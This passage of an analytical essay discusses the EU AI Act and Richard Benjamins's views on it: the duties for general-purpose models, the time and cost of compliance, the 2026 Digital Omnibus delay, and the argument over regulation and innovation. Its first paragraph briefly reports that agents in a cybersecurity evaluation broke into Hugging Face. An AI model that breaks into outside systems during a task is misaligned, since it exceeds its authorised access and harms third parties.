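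Some dangers also arise before a customer chooses any use. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the month before. A defender of use-case assessment could reasonably answer that running the evaluation was itself a use, and that OpenAI should have assessed it. But that answer puts the duty on the developer, as the rules for models do.

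During the negotiations, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker proposed layered regulation to the German parliament, with minimum standards for all foundation models and additional rules for high-risk uses. The final Act is layered in a similar way. It requires providers of general-purpose models to document them, and providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them and reduce the risks. Complying with these rules does not show that a model is safe in a hospital, and whoever turns it into a medical product still has to address the risks of that use.

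This answers much of Benjamins's warning about assessing a technology in isolation, but leaves a problem with the Act's own logic. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, called the category of general-purpose models "inconsistent with a truly risk-based approach". *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an article on the December 2023 deal, also asks whether the new rules depart from the original proposal. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and by that definition they do, at least in part. The basic duties apply to a model because it is general, and the presumption of systemic risk rests on training computation, neither of which measures harm.

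The inconsistency is a good reason to keep revising the threshold, but a weaker reason to drop duties on models, because a law confined to listed uses would miss risks that no deployer can see or control. Legislators could have defended the model rules as a precaution. In *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) see these rules as a shift from reacting to technology to acting in advance, but doubt whether regulators can enforce the Act and keep it up to date.

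The precaution makes it harder for companies to know what the law requires of them. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that the Act turns systemic risk into a "flexible yet uncertain legal category" and builds the uncertainty into the law. A list of uses is more predictable, because a company can usually tell whether it is sorting job applications, while a developer may struggle to predict what regulators will regard as a large-scale risk two years later.

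There is no clear statement from Benjamins on the final rules for general-purpose models. Telefónica's account of the Brussels panel, held six weeks after the deal, reports that he supported transparency but includes no comment from him on those rules. The Mobile Europe article doesn't mention them either. He discussed generative AI and the Act on *The Road to Accountable AI*, a podcast released on 25 April 2024, but the published description doesn't give his position on either. His panel answer for the MIT magazine would be an argument against a law that declared models safe or unsafe in the abstract. The Act doesn't do that, so his answer doesn't show whether he would object to the Act.

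## 2024 to 2026: time and cost of compliance, and the dispute over innovation

In 2024, after leaving Telefónica, Benjamins said that two years was "just about the minimum an organization needs to prepare for the AI Act" and that many would struggle to be ready in that time. Most duties for high-risk systems were then due in August 2026, two years after the Act entered into force. By his estimate, a company that started even a few months late would probably miss the deadline.

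### Two years to prepare

His comment appeared in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Organizations Face Challenges in Timely Compliance With the EU AI Act*. The magazine had asked its panel whether organisations would be ready to meet the Act's requirements as they phased in over the next 12 months. Of the panel, 47% disagreed or strongly disagreed, 33% were neutral and 20% agreed. The article doesn't give Benjamins's own vote, and his remark doesn't show how he voted, because the main rules due within those 12 months were the bans and the duties for general-purpose models. Someone could expect companies to meet those and still doubt they would finish the high-risk work in two years.

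The magazine picked the panel by hand and quotes 22 of its members, so the percentages measure expert opinion, not how prepared companies were. It ran the panel with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which advises companies on AI risk and so gains when they feel unprepared. In BCG's own data, 72% of executives said their organisations were not prepared for AI regulation, according to UNLEASH's *BCG* (2025). Benjamins has had a similar interest since he founded RAIght.ai, so his estimate is worth checking against the actual compliance work.

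A company first has to find its AI systems. This can be slow in a large organisation, because departments buy software that contains AI without telling anyone centrally. Rainer Hoffmann of the German energy company EnBW thought that large organisations with many AI systems could not fully comply within a year, and named this search as the first difficulty. The company then has to classify each system, which takes someone who knows the law and someone who knows what the system does. Ayelet Israeli of Harvard Business School warned that a system may look low-risk only because nobody yet understands its consequences.

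The company must then write the technical documentation for each high-risk system it provides and test the system for accuracy, robustness and security. These jobs are hard to do in parallel. If the developers find in testing that a CV sorter marks down applicants with career breaks, they have to change the model, test it again and correct the documentation.

All of this needs people with scarce skills. Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity, which works on AI auditing, told the magazine that there were not enough qualified people in the world. The scarcity of expertise in AI ethics also came up in Benjamins's April 2024 podcast interview, according to Wharton's *Dr. Richard Benjamins discusses Telefónica's journey towards responsible AI*. In an earlier panel answer, he said that most companies had only a weak connection between their technical AI teams and the teams responsible for social and environmental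 matters. He suggested appointing a temporary chief responsible AI officer to bring them together, and later held a post with that title.

Telefónica's experience supports his estimate. Even with principles and a questionnaire already in place, the company took one to two years to move from piloting its fuller governance model to adopting a binding internal rule. A company starting from nothing could easily need more than two years. But Telefónica had no legal deadline, and a firm with three AI systems has far less to do than a telecoms group.

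Other panellists disagreed with him, some more optimistic and some more pessimistic. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore expected established companies with compliance teams to be fine, while Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation guessed that working out what the Act means in real products would take "the better part of a decade". Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, pointed out that the EU's AI Office had promised a grace period before fines.

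### Late standards and new dates

Companies never had to meet the August 2026 deadline for high-risk systems. The Commission proposed amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, on 19 November 2025, and the European Parliament (2026) adopted the agreed text on 16 June 2026. The Council followed on 29 June, and the amendments entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to Software Improvement Group's *A comprehensive EU AI Act Summary [Aug 2026 update]* (2026).

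The Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postpones the duties for Annex III uses by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products by one year, to 2 August 2028. It did not postpone the Commission's power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and that power began on 2 August 2026. Most of the transparency duties started the same day, but providers whose generative systems were already on the market got four more months to mark their output.

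The main official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The Act requires, for example, an appropriate level of accuracy, and a harmonised standard tells a provider how to measure and document it. A provider that follows a standard published in the EU's Official Journal gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume its system meets the corresponding legal requirement unless they can show otherwise. The Commission asked the two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards in May 2023. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated version) reports that they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the rest were still in development.

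National authorities were late too, and the Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on classifying systems. The preamble to the Omnibus concedes that the delays caused "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected". A company that started compliance work in August 2024 would have been documenting its systems without knowing exactly what it had to prove.

The new dates give companies three years and four months from the Act's entry into force to comply for Annex III uses, so EU lawmakers now agree with Benjamins that two years was tight. But they moved the deadline mainly because public bodies were behind schedule, while his published remark was about how long companies need. It is still unknown whether a company with a full set of standards could have been ready in two years.

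Under the new timetable, a company that waited for the first standard in October 2026 had about 14 months until December 2027, well under his estimated minimum, and most of the other standards were still missing. The Commission had proposed starting the duties six or 12 months after it confirmed that the standards were ready. The negotiators instead chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but give companies less time to prepare if the standards are delayed again. In a statement published by the software industry lobby BSA (2026), Workday, which supplies personnel software, supported the delay but told businesses not to pause their preparations.

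The Omnibus also clarifies an exemption that could matter more than the extra months. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the deadline, it can keep selling that system afterwards without meeting the new duties, unless it significantly changes the design. A firm short of time could therefore launch in November 2027, but it would then have a reason to avoid improving its product. The exemption probably helps firms less if their products run on frequently updated language models.

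Critics disagreed about the delay's shortcomings. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thought that the Act's requirements for high-risk systems were too demanding and that the Omnibus had only postponed them. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group, suggested that the Omnibus might have made complicated rules worse. Digital-rights organisations worried instead that late enforcement leaves people less protected. Benjamins does not seem to have commented publicly on the postponement.

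### What compliance costs

In his panel answers and his interview with Mobile Europe, Benjamins gave no cost figure and said nothing about what the Act would cost small firms. Compliance costs are also absent from the published descriptions of his two April 2024 podcast interviews, with Wharton's Kevin Werbach and with Trustworthy AI (2024).

The available estimates of compliance costs are rough. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra costs per system for certain high-risk systems. A Korean news report, *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담* (송, 2026), gives about €29,300 per system per year. That figure is within the Commission's range but may come from the same original calculation, so it is weak evidence that the range is right. Both estimates are forecasts, since the high-risk duties have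 not started to apply. The Omnibus acknowledges that the burden was "heavier than expected", which suggests that early estimates were too low, but it does not quantify the difference.

A modest compliance cost can matter a great deal to a small firm. In an invented example, two providers each sell one CV-sorting tool for €10,000 a year per customer. Each makes a 10% profit before compliance costs and spends €30,000 a year on compliance.

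| | Small provider | Large provider |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 20 | 2,000 |
| Yearly sales | €200,000 | €20 million |
| Profit before compliance | €20,000 | €2 million |
| Compliance cost | €30,000 | €30,000 |
| Cost as a share of sales | 15% | 0.15% |
| Profit after compliance | –€10,000 | €1.97 million |
| Price rise needed to recover the cost | €1,500 | €15 |

The small provider now loses money, and if it raises its price by 15% it will probably lose customers to its competitor. The large provider would in practice spend more than €30,000, because monitoring 2,000 customers is more work than monitoring 20. But even €300,000 would be only 1.5% of its sales.

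The result depends heavily on whether the cost recurs. If the €30,000 were a one-time expense that the small firm could spread over five years, it would be €6,000 a year, or 3% of sales, and the firm would stay profitable. But some of the work does recur, such as monitoring the system and updating its documentation. Compliance software like RAIght.ai's could reduce the cost, because the vendor spreads the expense of designing the process over many customers, but each provider still has to test its own system.

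The original Act let only microenterprises use a simplified quality management system. The Omnibus extends this option to all small and medium-sized enterprises, and extends several of the Act's other measures for small firms to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the official definition of a medium-sized firm. This should reduce paperwork for these companies, but a small provider of a CV sorter must still show that the tool is accurate and that a person can override it.

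### Good governance and legal duties

While he was at Telefónica, Benjamins disagreed with the panel statement that responsible AI constrains innovation. He argued that a company which stops wasting resources on innovations "that we don't want to happen" has more to spend on others. This argument is convincing for a product that would have failed or caused a scandal, but less so for a harmful product that makes money, because the company loses income by dropping it.

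Benjamins gave a talk at the Universidad Europea in Madrid in March 2024. According to two students who reported on it, Urbaneja and Jerez (2024), he said that companies had economic incentives to be responsible with AI because people prefer a company that behaves conscientiously.

He developed the argument in the Mobile Europe interview. The article is undated, but it mentions a roadmap "launched last September" by the GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association. That launch was in September 2024, so the interview dates from between autumn 2024 and summer 2025. Benjamins called the supposed trade-off between regulation and innovation "largely an overhyped discussion" and argued that responsible practices benefit a business. He said investors increasingly ask for them when they look at a company's environmental, social and governance (ESG) policies, customers and employees want them, and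 companies that have them find it easier to recruit scarce talent.

His last reason was that staff in a company with clear roles and checks can experiment more freely, because they know somebody will catch a mistake before it does damage. He compared this to a sandbox.

He offered thin evidence for these benefits. He said that some studies found that more than 65% of employees "look at those things", but he did not name the studies, and employees may look at a company's social impact without turning down a job over it. The safety-net argument is plausible, since a team that fears a scandal may well avoid AI altogether, but it depends on the checks being quick and useful. In 2019 Benjamins and his colleagues had themselves argued that committees slow innovation down.

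The magazine presented all this as a defence of regulation. It introduced Benjamins as arguing that "intelligent regulation" boosts innovation, and used the heading "Regulation does not squash innovation". But the benefits he listed come from good governance, which a company can adopt without any law. If investors and recruits reward responsible companies as much as he thought, many companies would adopt the checks anyway. The Act would then mainly affect companies that had decided the rewards were too small, and by their own calculation compliance would cost them more than it was worth.

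A company that designs its own voluntary checks can spend an hour on a harmless system and a month on a dangerous one. Under the Act, however, a provider of a high-risk system has to complete the required documentation and assessment even if its engineers are sure the system is safe. It may have to hold back a finished product until the paperwork is ready. None of the reasons Benjamins gave in the interview shows that the extra work and delay are small.

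The strongest evidence against him comes from people who made the law. In *Artificial intelligence in Europe* (Samila, 2024), an interview published by the business school IESE, the Act's chief architect, Gabriele Mazzini, acknowledged that Europe's preference for preventing harm in advance could restrict innovation, because it sets limits while the technology is still developing. In the Omnibus, lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties partly to avoid "a significant increase in implementation costs". This shows that the Act was expensive to prepare for, especially without standards, but not how many products companies abandoned or delayed because of it, which is the figure needed to settle the argument.

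The better case for law helping innovation is that it can provide permission and supervised testing, which a company cannot arrange for itself. For example, a company that wants to test a credit model for ethnic bias needs data on ethnicity, which privacy law restricts. The Omnibus allows providers and deployers to process such data to find and correct bias, if no other data will do and they delete it afterwards. The Act also requires each member state to take part in a regulatory sandbox, where companies can develop systems under an authority's guidance. The Omnibus lets the AI Office set up another at EU level, with priority access for smaller firms. These sandboxes are close to the safety net that Benjamins described, but member states have until August 2027 to get theirs running.

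### "Catch up later again"

In the same interview, Benjamins acknowledged strong political pushback against regulation of any kind, even on climate. He said self-regulation was therefore "even becoming more important in the coming years", but thought regulation would "catch up later again". This was a political forecast, and he did not say that he preferred company rules to law. He described regulation, self-regulation and international recommendations from bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO as different ways of being responsible.

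He was optimistic about his own industry and said that telecoms companies led in the responsible use of AI, citing the GSMA roadmap, to which Telefónica had contributed. To reach the roadmap's fifth and highest level, a company must have a governance model with defined roles that ensures it registers every AI system and analyses each one for risks. Companies also need to list and classify their AI systems for the Act, so operators that reach the top level will have finished some of the slowest work. However, operators use the roadmap to measure their own progress, and the existence of a fifth level does not show how many have reached it.

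The first half of his forecast came true within about two years. The Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, after pressure from the US government and American technology companies, although Software Improvement Group thought the missing standards were a bigger cause than the politics. The second half now has an official date, though it could change. Until December 2027, a job applicant unfairly rejected by a CV sorter can still rely on privacy and discrimination law, but the company's own rules will often determine whether anyone tested the sorter for bias before using it.
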